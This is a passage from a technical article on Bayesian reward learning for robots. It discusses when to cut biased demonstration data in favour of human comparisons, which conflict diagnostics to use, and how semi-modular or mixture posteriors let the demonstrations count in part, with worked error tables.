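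Suppose the shortcut past the stairwell saves time worth 1 unit, and the comparisons establish only that the penalty for passing the stairs is between 0 and 8. The worst-case loss is 7 units for the shortcut and 1 for the detour, which loses that unit if the stairs turn out not to matter. A robot that has to commit to one route should therefore take the detour. If a demonstration establishes that the penalty is at least 2, the detour is certainly right and its worst-case loss falls to zero, so cutting the demonstration would raise that loss back to 1.

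This calculation assumes that the true reward satisfies every constraint. A demonstration interpreted with a wrong model can rule out the true reward, and then the worst case over the remaining rewards guarantees nothing. Suppose the person steered close to the stairwell only because the joystick pulled that way, and the learner concludes that the cost is below 0.5. The robot will then take the shortcut and expect to lose nothing, even if the real cost is 8. The cut protects against this mistake, and acting on the worst case keeps the robot away from the stairs while their cost is unknown.

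The other remedy is to ask better questions. Larian and colleagues' teaching algorithm first picks environments that reveal different trade-offs, then picks queries within them. With comparisons alone, it brought the loss in unfamiliar lava worlds close to zero. The algorithm needs to know the true reward, so a real designer could not expect to choose as well. But a designer can find gaps in the comparisons without knowing the reward, by checking how much the posterior differs from the prior. If the variance of some weight, or combination of weights, has hardly fallen, the comparisons contained almost no information about it. A few new pairs that differ in that respect would fill the gap before the designer cuts the demonstrations.

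## Deciding whether to cut and which channel to trust

A cut helps when the demonstrations' bias is larger than the chance variation between the two channels' estimates, but the designer does not know the bias. The designer can only measure how far the channels disagree and how well each posterior predicts new data. These measurements detect large faults such as the joystick's. They work poorly for moderate biases, where the decision is hardest, and they don't show which channel is wrong.

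### Comparing the two estimates

The simplest check is to estimate the reward twice, once from the comparisons and once from the demonstrations, and divide the difference by the standard deviation that chance alone would give it:

z = (θ̂_D − θ̂_P) / √(v_P + v_D)

Here θ̂_D and θ̂_P are the two estimates, and v_D and v_P are their variances. If both likelihoods are correct, z falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time, so a value outside that range suggests a conflict. With ten joystick demonstrations and ten comparisons, z averages about −2.7 and falls outside the range roughly three times in four.

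The calculation takes seconds, but it needs demonstrations that can determine the reward on their own. If the demonstration model contains an unknown push λ, the demonstrations determine only 2θ − λ, and the apparent conflict depends on the designer's prior for λ. If β_D is unknown, the demonstrations don't determine the scale of the reward, so the designer can compare only the signs and ratios of the weights. A wrong β_D can also cause a false alarm, because assuming too little noise makes v_D too small, and ordinary scatter in the demonstrations then looks like bias.

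When the reward has many weights, a single test of all of them can miss an error in one. Suppose the demonstrations are off by two standard deviations on one of ten weights, and the ten differences are independent. A test of that weight alone detects the error 52% of the time, but the usual chi-squared test of all ten detects it only about 21% of the time. Testing every weight separately produces more false alarms, so it helps to decide beforehand which weights the interface is likely to distort.

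### Why a passed test is weak evidence

At the break-even bias, b equals √(v_P + v_D), so z has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. It exceeds 1.96 with probability 16.8% and falls below −1.96 with probability 0.2%, so a two-sided 5% test detects the break-even bias about 17% of the time. More data does not change this figure, because the break-even bias shrinks along with the standard deviation of the difference.

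The next table uses the earlier example, with v_P = 0.04 and v_D = 0.0025. The last column gives the expected squared error of a designer who cuts when the test finds a conflict and otherwise keeps the joint posterior.

| Bias, in standard deviations of the difference | Test detects it | Cut error | Joint error | Error when the test decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
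| 1 (break-even) | 17% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.040 | 0.153 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.040 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.040 | 0.605 | 0.048 |

Passing the test does not justify using the joint posterior, because at a bias of two standard deviations the test passes almost half the time, and the joint posterior's error is then nearly four times the cut posterior's. Using the test to choose between the two is safer than always using the joint posterior, but at intermediate biases it is worse than always cutting.

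The 5% level is a convention for scientific claims and has no special relevance to this decision. On average, z² exceeds the squared standardised bias by one, so z² − 1 is an unbiased estimate of it. The estimated bias passes the break-even point when z² is above 2, so the rule is to cut when z is outside ±1.41. This rule cuts unbiased demonstrations 16% of the time, but it detects the break-even bias 35% of the time and lowers the error from 0.094 to 0.064 when the bias is two standard deviations. A needless cut adds a limited amount of error, while a large bias can add any amount, so a designer who fears large biases could reasonably set the threshold lower still.

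### Conflict checks for modular models

Statisticians have a more general check that does not need a demonstration-only estimate. Chakraborty, Nott and colleagues (2022), in *Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference*, measure how much the suspect data change the belief about the shared parameters. In the notation used here, their statistic is

G(D) = KL( p(θ | P, D) ‖ p(θ | P) )

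Even good demonstrations change the belief somewhat, so the designer has to find out how large a change to expect if the model is right:

1. Draw a reward θ from the posterior given the comparisons, and demonstrator parameters λ from their prior.
2. Simulate as many demonstrations as the person gave, and compute G for them.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one.

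A very small share means that the real demonstrations moved the belief further than would be likely if the model were correct. In the joystick example with two candidate rewards, only sets with eight or more short paths out of ten move the belief as far as the real ones did. After five clean comparisons, such sets have a probability of about 1 in 24,000 under the model, so the check clearly detects the problem with the joystick.

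Each simulated dataset requires computing a new posterior. Chakraborty and colleagues, who work with models whose likelihoods are too hard to compute, avoid this repeated work by fitting a single mixture of normals to simulated pairs of parameters and data summaries. The fitted mixture gives an approximate posterior for any dataset. The method needs a short list of summaries that capture what matters in the data, which may be hard to find for long demonstrations.

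The check's extra steps add no power in the simplest case, with one reward weight and normal estimates. G then depends on the demonstrations only through z², and the share in the last step equals the two-sided p-value of z, so the check also detects the break-even bias only 17% of the time.

One of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples shows that a wrong module can be harmless. Their model of spreading cells fails to reproduce how the cells cluster, but researchers mainly want to know how fast the cells multiply. Cutting off the clustering data hardly changed the estimated growth rate, because those data contain almost no information about it. Similarly, a joystick that pulls left will not distort a weight on battery use if both paths use the same power.

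The check did support a cut in their model of jumps in the S&P 500 share index. They estimated the jumps from price movements within each day and cut off the daily returns. The tail probability was very small, and the cut posterior gave smaller and less variable jumps than the full one. In a simplified version built for forecasting, they instead trusted the daily returns and cut off the within-day data, because jumps entered that model only through the daily returns. The check found a conflict in both models, but the structure of each model determined which source to trust.

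Frazier and Nott provide diagnostics for a related question, how uncertainty about the shared parameters affects the suspect module's own parameters. They split the variance of λ into two parts:

Var(λ) = E[Var(λ | θ)] + Var(E[λ | θ])

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known, and the second comes from not knowing the reward. For the joystick, the estimated push is 2θ + 1.4, with a variance of about 0.63 from having only ten demonstrations. If the comparisons leave θ with a variance of 0.04, that adds 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, or about a fifth of the total. Collecting more demonstrations would therefore reduce the uncertainty about the push more than collecting more comparisons would. This breakdown is useful for planning, but it cannot reveal a conflict because it assumes the demonstration model is correct.

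### Scoring predictions

Another approach is to choose the posterior that predicts best. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this for modular models. The designer predicts each comparison from the ones before it, adds up the log probabilities given to the actual answers, and chooses the posterior with the higher total. The total is log p(P) without the demonstrations and log p(P | D) when the starting belief already includes them.

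The five clean comparisons in the joystick example score −1.3 on their own and −10.5 after the demonstrations, so the demonstrations make the person's actual answers about 9,700 times less probable.

Jacob and colleagues recommend first choosing the distribution of the shared parameters that best predicts the trusted data. The analyst then chooses, from the posteriors that keep this distribution, the one that best predicts the suspect data. The order matters because a parameter's meaning can change when a misspecified module helps to estimate it. In reward learning, θ should still describe what the person wants, rather than become whatever best explains how the joystick moved.

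They tried this on three problems, each with two modules. Two of the problems, the biased measurements and the cervical cancer data, are familiar. In the third, some of 1,000 simulated people receive a treatment that has no effect. The trusted module correctly models who gets treated, and the suspect module wrongly models the outcome. Higher scores are better, but only scores for the same data can be compared.

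| Problem | Trusted data: trusted module alone | Trusted data: full model | Suspect data: cut | Suspect data: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased measurements | −144.5 | −165.0 | −1,443.4 | −1,423.2 |
| Cervical cancer | −64.8 | −74.9 | 11,176 | 11,285.1 |
| Treatment effect | −632.9 | −664.4 | −648.7 | −646.2 |

The trusted module alone predicts the trusted data best in all three problems, so the procedure selects the cut. For the biased measurements, even the prior (−151.4) did better than the full posterior. But the full model predicts the suspect data better than the cut does in all three problems, including the treatment problem, where it wrongly estimates a treatment effect while the cut estimate is close to zero. A reward learner that chose between posteriors by how well they predict held-out demonstrations would also wrongly choose the full posterior, because a reward that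 favours the rug predicts the next pull of the joystick very well.

The paper by Jacob and colleagues also covers a model of 30 studies, one of which had a mean far from the others. The cut predicted that study's data better, and the two methods did about equally well on the rest. So scoring each group separately can locate a problem, and a designer could score sessions, rooms or demonstrators in the same way.

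#### Where predictive scores fail

The score for the comparisons depends on the prior, because the early predictions rely on little else. With the variances from the earlier table and a prior centred on the comparisons' own estimate, including the demonstrations gives the better score when z is within ±1.8 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and within ±2.8 if it is 10. The vaguer prior makes the early predictions worse, so even biased demonstrations improve on it. But the designer wants to know whether the demonstrations still help after all the comparisons are in.

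Scoring only held-out comparisons avoids this problem but takes a lot of data. At a bias of 0.3 in the same example, the joint posterior has twice the squared error of the cut. The cut then scores better by about 0.02 per held-out comparison on average, but the difference varies by about 0.34 from one comparison to the next, so it would take roughly a thousand held-out comparisons for the average difference to reach two standard errors. A designer with a thousand spare comparisons would do better to use them to learn the reward, since they would determine it to within about 0.03 and leave little reason to use the demonstrations.

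### A conflict does not identify the faulty channel

Swapping the two channels changes the sign of z but not its size. The predictive score has a similar symmetry. By Bayes' theorem,

log p(P | D) − log p(P) = log p(D | P) − log p(D)

so the demonstrations harm predictions of the comparisons exactly as much as the comparisons harm predictions of the demonstrations. For the biased measurements, Jacob and colleagues' scores fall by 20.5 in both directions. (In the other two problems the published falls differ, perhaps because of how they approximated the scores.) If five biased comparisons contradicted ten honest demonstrations, all of these numbers could look the same.

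Choosing which channel to trust therefore requires outside knowledge. The most direct way to get it is to give the person a task whose reward is already known, collect both kinds of feedback, and see which one departs from what that reward implies. Facts about the interface also help. A joystick that moves the robot when nobody is touching it is faulty regardless of the comparison data, and an engineer can find that out without statistics.

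Sometimes both channels are accurate but measure different preferences. People may want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Their demonstrations may accurately show how they like to drive, while their comparisons show how they like to be driven. The designer should then trust the comparisons, because the car needs to learn how people like to be driven.

Comparisons can also be the faulty channel. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), argue that people judge a behaviour partly by what they expect the robot to do next. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Someone who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, but if the trained car drives imperfectly, following that preference can send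 it off the cliff. In their model, the best belief is an accurate one about what the robot will be able to do after training, and they bound the loss from holding a different one. In their study, simple interventions could change people's beliefs about a robot's abilities and, with them, their preferences.

Someone demonstrating the drive may not make this mistake, because they know their own skill and would stay away from the cliff if they doubted it. If the demonstrations and comparisons conflicted in this way, that would be a reason to distrust the comparisons, and cutting the demonstrations would remove the better evidence.

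### Faults that both channels share

All of these checks look for disagreement, so they miss a fault that pushes both channels the same way. Suppose the comparisons and the demonstrations have the same bias b. Then z averages zero, and the expected squared errors are

cut: b² + v_P

joint: b² + v_P v_D / (v_P + v_D)

The joint posterior is always more accurate than the cut one, because cutting loses precision without reducing the bias. With b = 0.5 and the usual variances, the error is 0.252 for the joint posterior and 0.290 for the cut. Both estimates are poor, and the agreement between the channels would falsely reassure the designer.

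A false belief about the environment is a likely source of shared faults. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested its effect in a randomised trial with 211 participants (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, August 2026). Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. They all had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two paths, correcting a path by dragging points on it, and interrupting a path by placing obstacles, which stood in for an off switch. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn what the ground was really like.

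The researchers scored each person's feedback by whether it more closely matched the best paths for slippery ground or for stable ground. Reading that the ground was stable moved the feedback about one standard deviation towards the shorter, riskier paths. Participants' own ratings of the danger accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of this shift among those whose maps showed grass and 0.33 among those whose maps showed ice. The rest came about in other ways, which might include a wish to go along with the instructions. The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, and Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching between them would not remove the problem. Shaheen writes in a summary that standard methods can treat a misconception as a true preference.

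The trial is good evidence that a misconception can corrupt comparisons. It is weaker evidence about demonstrations, which the researchers used only to measure how people behaved before they read the instructions. A person who thinks the edge is slippery would presumably avoid it when demonstrating too, but the trial did not test this. The instructions were blunt, nearly all the participants came from one university, and nobody trained a reward model on the feedback. A subtler misconception in a real robot task could have a smaller effect.

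The learner can also introduce a shared fault. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that cannot see the full state of the environment. For example, a robot might have to infer from a camera image whether a floor is wet. The learner uses an imperfect model of the environment to estimate the hidden state at each step, then learns the reward from comparisons as if those estimates were right.

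Their bound on the reward error has one part that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and another that depends on how wrong the state estimates are. More comparisons do not directly reduce the second part, which grows roughly with the square root of the estimation error, so halving it would require state estimates four times as accurate. The real error could be smaller, since this is only an upper bound. The theorem assumes that people answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so comparisons can mislead the learner even when the people giving them are not at fault. If the learner uses the same state estimates to interpret demonstrations, the estimation error affects both channels.

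To find a shared fault, the designer needs evidence that does not depend on the same belief. Participants in the trial used a five-point scale to rate the risk of slipping, and a designer could ask a similar question before collecting any feedback. Letting people watch the robot act might correct their beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues warn that a cautious person may never let the robot try the action that would show their belief is wrong.

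### What counts as the better posterior

Even a designer who knew the true reward would have to decide what makes the cut posterior better or worse than the joint one. Suppose the true penalty is 1 for crossing the rug and 2 for passing close to the stairs, and the comparisons cover only rugs. The cut posterior then estimates the rug penalty correctly but leaves the stairs penalty at its prior mean of zero. The joint posterior estimates the penalties at 0.4 for the rug and 1.5 for the stairs, because the demonstrator kept away from the stairs but used the faulty joystick near the rug.

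| Criterion | Cut | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the two weights | 4.00 | 0.61 |
| Average log score on new rug comparisons (β = 2) | −0.37 | −0.47 |
| Loss where crossing the rug saves 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss where passing the stairs saves 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss where crossing the rug saves 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The joint posterior has lower parameter error, but the cut predicts comparisons better. The last three rows give the regret, which is how much worse the robot does than the best possible policy. Which method has lower regret depends on the house. Held-out comparisons are a poor guide to regret if they have the same gaps as the training comparisons.

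Whether the cut or the full posterior predicts better can depend on the scoring rule, even for a single prediction task. Chakraborty and colleagues used both posteriors to forecast 250 days of share returns. The cut posterior did better on the logarithmic score (−0.670 against −0.690), and the full posterior did better on the quadratic score (0.617 against 0.612). They call these differences minor in practical terms, although the two posteriors differed clearly on the jumps. A large difference in parameter estimates can therefore matter very little for a particular use.

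Jacob and colleagues treat the choice of criterion as a decision problem. Ideally, the analyst scores each posterior by how well the actions based on it turn out. When this is impractical, they offer the logarithmic score as a default. For a robot, the natural criterion is regret, but nobody can compute it without the true reward. The designer can instead train one policy on each posterior and look for situations where the two behave differently. If they behave the same wherever the robot will work, the choice between the posteriors doesn't affect its behaviour there. Where the policies differ, the designer can show the person both behaviours and ask which is better. A few dozen such comparisons could be more useful than a thousand random ones, because each concerns a decision that depends on the cut. Any false belief that affects the person's other comparisons would still affect these.

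### When to cut

Cutting is most justified when the designer has a specific reason to suspect the demonstrations but not the comparisons, such as an awkward controller or a task that people can judge but not perform. The comparisons must also cover the trade-offs the robot will face, and be numerous enough that losing the demonstrations does little harm. The case for cutting is stronger if the robot asks for help when it is unsure, because a biased joint posterior is overconfident and would make it ask too rarely. Under these conditions, a designer should cut even if a conflict test finds nothing.

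Cutting the demonstrations is hardest to justify when they are only mildly biased and the comparisons are few or leave out something dangerous, like the stairs. It is also wrong when outside evidence suggests that the comparisons are the faulty channel. If the person misunderstands the environment in a way that affects everything they do, neither posterior will be right, so the designer should correct the misunderstanding and collect the feedback again.

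## Letting the demonstrations count in part

A designer who cannot tell whether to cut can give the demonstrations some influence on the reward, but less than the joint posterior gives them. In the running example, with v_P = 0.04 and v_D = 0.0025, the cut and joint posteriors both have an expected squared error of 0.040 at the break-even bias. Counting the demonstrations at about a twentieth of their full strength reduces the error to 0.021. A distribution between the cut and joint posteriors is called a semi-modular posterior, and the influence parameter γ (gamma) sets how close it is to each.

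### Weakening the demonstrations in two stages

Carmona and Nicholls build the semi-modular posterior in two stages. For a reward learner they would be:

1. Learn θ from the comparisons at full strength and from the demonstrations with their likelihood raised to the power γ. This stage uses a temporary copy of the demonstrator parameters, λ̃:

   p_γ(θ, λ̃ | P, D) ∝ p(θ) · p(P | θ) · p(λ̃ | θ) · p(D | θ, λ̃)^γ

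2. Throw away λ̃, keep the distribution of θ, and learn λ again from p(λ | θ, D), with the demonstrations at full strength.

Raising a likelihood to a power multiplies its logarithm by that power, so at γ = 0.2 ten demonstrations count as much as two. At γ = 0 the demonstration likelihood is 1 for every reward, so the comparisons alone determine θ and the result is the cut posterior. At γ = 1, stage 1 is ordinary Bayesian learning and stage 2 draws λ from the joint posterior's conditional distribution, so the result is the joint posterior.

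The power posterior, an older and simpler tool, raises a doubtful likelihood to a power below one, which weakens the data for every parameter that depends on them. If the learner stopped after stage 1, it would learn about the demonstrator from weakened demonstrations. At γ = 0 it would learn nothing about the demonstrator, and its estimate of the joystick's push would stay at the prior, whereas stage 2 recovers the full 3.4. Carmona and Nicholls point out that stage 2 does not change the distribution of θ, so a designer who wants only the reward can skip it.

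In MAVRL, the designer could multiply the demonstration log-likelihood by γ while training the reward encoder, then freeze the encoder and fit the demonstrator parameters without that weighting. In a toy version of MAVRL's objective, the encoder learns a reward gap of 0.76 with γ = 0.2, compared with 0.43 at full influence (γ = 1) and 1 with a cut (γ = 0). Nobody appears to have tried this on the real system.

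#### The simulated example

Carmona and Nicholls tested their method on a smaller version of the biased-measurement problem, with 25 unbiased measurements with a standard deviation of 2 and 50 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, all biased by 1. The prior for the bias is too optimistic, since it is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average over 1,000 simulated datasets, an intermediate γ gave better predictions of new data and better estimates of the quantity of interest and the bias than either the cut or the joint posterior.

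In 36% of datasets, the best γ was strictly between 0 and 1. Using the best γ for each dataset, the estimate of the quantity of interest was more accurate than the cut's in 46% of datasets, equally accurate in 53.8% and less accurate in 0.2%. These figures show what an ideal choice of γ can achieve, because γ was chosen using a score based on the true distribution of the data.

The example also shows that equal changes in γ can have very unequal effects. By direct calculation, the expected squared error is 0.204 for the joint posterior, 0.160 for the cut, and 0.138 at the best fixed γ, which is only 0.026. Halving γ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the biased measurements' share of the estimate only from 37% to 36%, because the prior uncertainty about the bias is what mainly limits their influence, and γ does not affect the prior. A designer who tried γ in steps of 0.1 would get an error of 0.157 at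 best and might conclude that partial influence is not worth the trouble.

In 2022, Nicholls and colleagues proposed a variant that averages over λ, then raises the result, p(D | θ), to the power γ. The weight of the suspect data is then proportional to γ, and γ = 0.26 gives the same best estimate. This variant is harder to compute because it needs the integral over λ, which the temporary copy avoids.

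### The best influence for one reward weight

When the reward has a single weight and the demonstration model has no parameters of its own, the best γ has a simple formula. The papers discussed here do not state it, but it follows from the assumptions behind the break-even rule. With influence γ, the learner treats the demonstrations as if their variance were v_D/γ, so their share of the estimate is

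w = γv_P / (γv_P + v_D)

and the expected squared error is

w²(b² + v_D) + (1 − w)²v_P

The error is smallest when

γ = v_D / (v_D + b²)

The denominator is the expected squared error of an estimate from the demonstrations alone. The best γ is therefore the fraction of that error due to chance, the part the learner already allows for. It does not depend on the number of comparisons.

| Bias (b) | Best γ | Error at best γ | Cut error | Joint error |
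|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0095 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 0.206 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0345 | 0.040 | 0.224 |

Counting the demonstrations in part improves accuracy most near the break-even point, where the designer finds it hardest to choose between the cut and the joint posterior. It is only slightly more accurate than the joint posterior when the bias is small, or than the cut when the bias is large.

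The improvement in calibration is larger. At the best γ, the posterior's variance equals its expected squared error, and its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% to 97% of the time at every bias in the table. The joint posterior's intervals contain it only 51% of the time at a bias of 0.1.

Achieving these figures requires knowing b. Suppose the designer sets γ to 0.056, the right value for the break-even bias. If the demonstrations turn out to be unbiased, the error is 0.012, still far below the cut's 0.040. But if the bias is 0.5, the error is 0.067, well above the cut's. Any fixed γ above zero has this weakness, because the error keeps growing with the square of the bias.

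#### Why a fixed γ eventually fails

As people give more demonstrations, v_D shrinks and the best γ shrinks with it. The weight that the demonstrations should have, measured as a precision (one divided by a variance), is

γ / v_D = 1 / (v_D + b²)

which can never exceed 1/b². In the running example each close comparison contributes a precision of 1. Demonstrations with a bias of 0.1 should therefore never count for more than 100 comparisons, however many the learner collects, and with a bias of 0.5 they should never count for more than four.

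A designer who chooses γ once and then keeps collecting demonstrations will break this limit. With 16 demonstrated steps and a bias of 0.5, the best γ is 0.01. If the designer keeps that value while the number of steps grows to 1,600, the demonstrations have a precision of about 400 instead of 4, and the error rises to 0.22, more than five times the error with the cut.

### Mixing the two posteriors

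Another way to give the demonstrations partial influence is to compute both posteriors and mix them. Frazier and Nott study the mixture

p_ω(θ | P, D) = (1 − ω) · p(θ | P) + ω · p(θ | P, D)

where the weight ω (omega) runs from 0 for the cut to 1 for the joint posterior. The learner draws a reward from the joint posterior with probability ω and otherwise from the cut, then learns λ given that reward as before. The mean of the mixture lies a fraction ω of the way from the cut estimate to the joint one.

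Frazier and Nott calculate the weight from the data:

ω = min{1, tr(V_cut − V_joint) / ‖m_cut − m_joint‖²}

The cut and joint posteriors for θ have means m_cut and m_joint and covariance matrices V_cut and V_joint. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries, so the numerator is the total variance that the demonstrations remove. The denominator is the squared distance by which the demonstrations move the estimate. The weight is large when the demonstrations remove a lot of variance without moving the estimate far. If the numerator is negative, Frazier and Nott set the weight to zero.

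With one reward weight, normal estimates and a flat prior, the formula reduces to

ω = min{1, 1/z²}

where z is the standardised difference from the simple conflict test. The learner keeps the joint posterior when z is within ±1 and moves smoothly towards the cut outside that range. For the joystick, a z of −2.7 gives a weight of 0.14. The formula makes sense because the most accurate fixed weight is 1/(1 + δ²), where δ is the bias in standard deviations of the difference, and z² is an unbiased estimate of 1 + δ².

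The values of ω and γ are not interchangeable. At a bias of 0.1, the best mixture (ω = 0.81) and the best power (γ = 0.2) give the same point estimate.

#### Shrinkage and the inadmissibility theorem

The weight is based on James-Stein estimation. With three or more quantities to estimate, pulling all the estimates towards a fixed point can lower their total expected squared error whatever the true values are, provided that the pull weakens as the estimates get further from that point. In 1991 Green and Strawderman used this idea to combine an unbiased estimate with a possibly biased one. Frazier and Nott apply it to posteriors by pulling the cut estimate towards the joint one.

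They conclude that point estimates from the cut posterior are inadmissible, meaning that some other method does at least as well at every level of bias and better at some. They measure posterior risk, the average loss of posterior draws over repeated datasets. Under the local misspecification assumed in their large-sample result, the mixture's risk is no higher than the cut posterior's for any finite bias. It is also no higher than the joint posterior's when the bias is large enough relative to the precision lost by cutting.

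The theorem has a further condition that matters for small problems. Let M be the extra covariance of the cut over the joint posterior in large samples, and ‖M‖ its size in the direction where the cut loses most. For squared error, the numerator of the weight, scaled up by the sample size, must be positive and at most

2(tr M − 2‖M‖)

This is possible only if tr M is more than 2‖M‖, which requires at least three reward weights, with the lost precision spread among them. Demonstrator parameters don't help, because the rank of M is at most the number of reward weights. The practical formula above has tr M as its numerator, which is within the limit only if tr M is at least 4‖M‖, so the guarantee applies to this formula only with at least four reward weights.

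The next table gives the expected squared error of the posterior mean in the running example with only one reward weight. The last column uses the best fixed weight, which depends on the unknown bias.

| Bias, in standard deviations of the difference | Cut | Joint | Data-driven mixture | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
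| 2 | 0.040 | 0.153 | 0.057 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.341 | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.605 | 0.049 | 0.038 |

The data-driven mixture is more accurate than the cut only up to a bias of about 1.2 standard deviations. In Frazier and Nott's biased-mean simulation with one mean, the mixture had a lower error than the cut at every level of contamination, though only barely at the highest. The mixture is still a sensible compromise, because its error is never much above the cut's, and at biases of two or three standard deviations it is clearly more accurate than using a 5% conflict test to choose between the posteriors (0.094 and 0.076).

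Frazier and Nott stress that their condition is sufficient, not necessary. In their simulation with one outlying group among 100, they based the weight on a single parameter, and the mixture still did well. With ten measurements per group, its risk (multiplied by 100) was 2.97, compared with 3.58 for the cut posterior and 4.69 for the joint posterior. With five measurements per group, when the outlier was most extreme, the average weight fell to zero and the mixture matched the cut posterior. They prove more generally that if the demonstration model has a fixed error, the mixture converges on the cut posterior as data accumulate.

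The mixture is less useful as a statement of uncertainty. Frazier and Nott warn that its credible sets are not calibrated when ω is above zero. In the one-weight case its variance is

v_cut + (1 − 2ω)(v_cut − v_joint)

where v_cut and v_joint are the variances of the two posteriors. Whenever ω is below one half, the mixture is wider than the cut, because it keeps some probability on a distant joint estimate. A robot that asks for help when its posterior is wide would then ask more often than one using the cut alone.

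### Choosing the influence when the bias is unknown

The parameter γ describes how to learn from the data, not how the data arose, so the learner cannot give it a prior and estimate it from the same data as the reward. Choosing γ requires a separate criterion.

#### Predictive scores

Carmona and Nicholls try a range of values for γ and keep the one that best predicts new data. For the cervical cancer data, that value is γ = 0 or γ = 1 depending on which data are predicted, in line with Jacob and colleagues' comparison of the cut and the full model. A reward learner should therefore again choose γ by how well it predicts comparisons, not demonstrations.

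The choice of criterion can change the result considerably, as a study of ancient farming shows. Archaeologists wanted to know whether growing cities in Mesopotamia farmed more land less intensively, in which case larger sites should have used less manure. The manuring records were incomplete, and the suspect module fills the gaps using the size of each site. Carmona and Nicholls used their predictive score to select γ = 0.82, and the resulting odds in favour of the hypothesis were 117 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 under the cut. Frazier and Nott analysed the same data with their mixture. They got a weight of zero, a full cut, when they based the weight on the coefficient for the effect of site size, and weights between 0.2 and 1 when they based it on each of five site effects instead. Both methods correctly apply their own criteria, so the designer has to decide which criterion fits the purpose.

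Shortcuts for estimating predictive scores can also fail. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* describes tests on ten collections of historical text, in which a model groups the uses of a word such as "bank" by meaning. The tests used a single misspecified likelihood rather than two modules. Selecting the power by WAIC, a common shortcut that estimates predictive accuracy without held-out data, gave full strength for all ten. Comparison with the true meanings showed that some lower power was more accurate every time. Selecting the power by held-out text gave about 0.25 for "bank". For "bug" it gave 0.3, which was less accurate than full strength, although 0.4 would have been more accurate.

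#### Loss on known cases

The formula for the best γ suggests a more direct method. Its denominator, v_D + b², is the expected squared error of the demonstrations-only estimate, and a designer can measure that on tasks whose reward is already known. The person demonstrates several such tasks, the learner infers each reward from the demonstrations alone, and the designer averages the squared errors. Then

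γ = v_D / (average squared error)

If the estimates miss by 0.11 in a typical task, the average squared error is about 0.0125 and γ should be 0.2. The designer does not need to separate the bias from the noise, and the method still works when the bias changes direction from task to task. With ten tasks the average is uncertain by about 45%, which is usually good enough because the error changes slowly near the best γ. The main risk is that the known tasks are easier or use a different interface, making the bias smaller than in the real task.

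Battaglia and colleagues used a related criterion in 2025, choosing the settings with the smallest error on held-out labels. For a robot, the designer could score each γ by regret on the known tasks instead of by error in the weights, since regret is closer to what matters.

#### A posterior for γ

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* proposes setting aside some data, scoring each γ by how well it predicts them, and combining the scores with a prior p(γ). In the notation used here, with H for a set of held-out comparisons and H_j for a single one, the paper gives two versions:

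for prediction: p(γ | H) ∝ p(γ) · Π_j p_γ(H_j | P, D)

for estimation: p(γ | H) ∝ p(γ) · p_γ(H | P, D)

The prediction version scores each answer separately and multiplies the results, so evidence about γ builds up as H grows. The estimation version scores all the answers together. With many held-out answers, this amounts to measuring how much probability the original posterior gave to the parameter value that best describes the data. That is only one piece of evidence about γ, so γ stays uncertain however large H becomes. The estimation version suits a reward learner better in principle, because the goal is to find the right reward rather than to predict more answers.

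The paper tests both versions on simulated time series in which the model is wrong about the noise in one part of the data. Each of the 100 datasets had 60 blocks, 10 for fitting the model and 50 for choosing γ. When the model was wrong, the posterior with the chosen γ predicted new trusted data better than either the cut or the joint posterior. When the model was right, the joint posterior did better. The mean of the posterior for γ worked slightly better than its peak, probably because the mean avoids extreme values. After choosing γ, the analyst refits the model to all the data.

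Those tests used five sixths of the data to choose γ, which would be hard to spare with only 25 comparisons. A moderately biased demonstrator changes the probability of each held-out answer only slightly, so a small H would leave the posterior for γ close to its prior. The prior then matters a good deal, and the paper suggests giving some probability to exactly γ = 0, since a full cut is often best. With few comparisons, the designer would probably learn more from a handful of tasks with known rewards.

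### Several suspect channels

When several channels are suspect, a single γ would weaken a good channel as much as a bad one. In *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals*, Kock, Frazier and colleagues (2026) give each suspect module its own influence parameter. A copula model describes each variable's distribution separately and then how the variables move together, and they trust only the second part. With d suspect distributions there are 2^d ways to cut or keep each one, so they let each γ take any value from 0 to 1. They search for the best combination with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next.

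They applied the method to stock-market volatility and the yields of two grades of corporate bond. The search gave influences of 1.00 for volatility, 0.61 for the safer AAA bonds and 0.00 for the riskier BBB bonds. The better the assumed distribution fitted a variable, the more influence that variable had. The relationship between volatility and yields was symmetric under the ordinary posterior but strongly asymmetric under the new one, which was closer to the pattern in the raw data.

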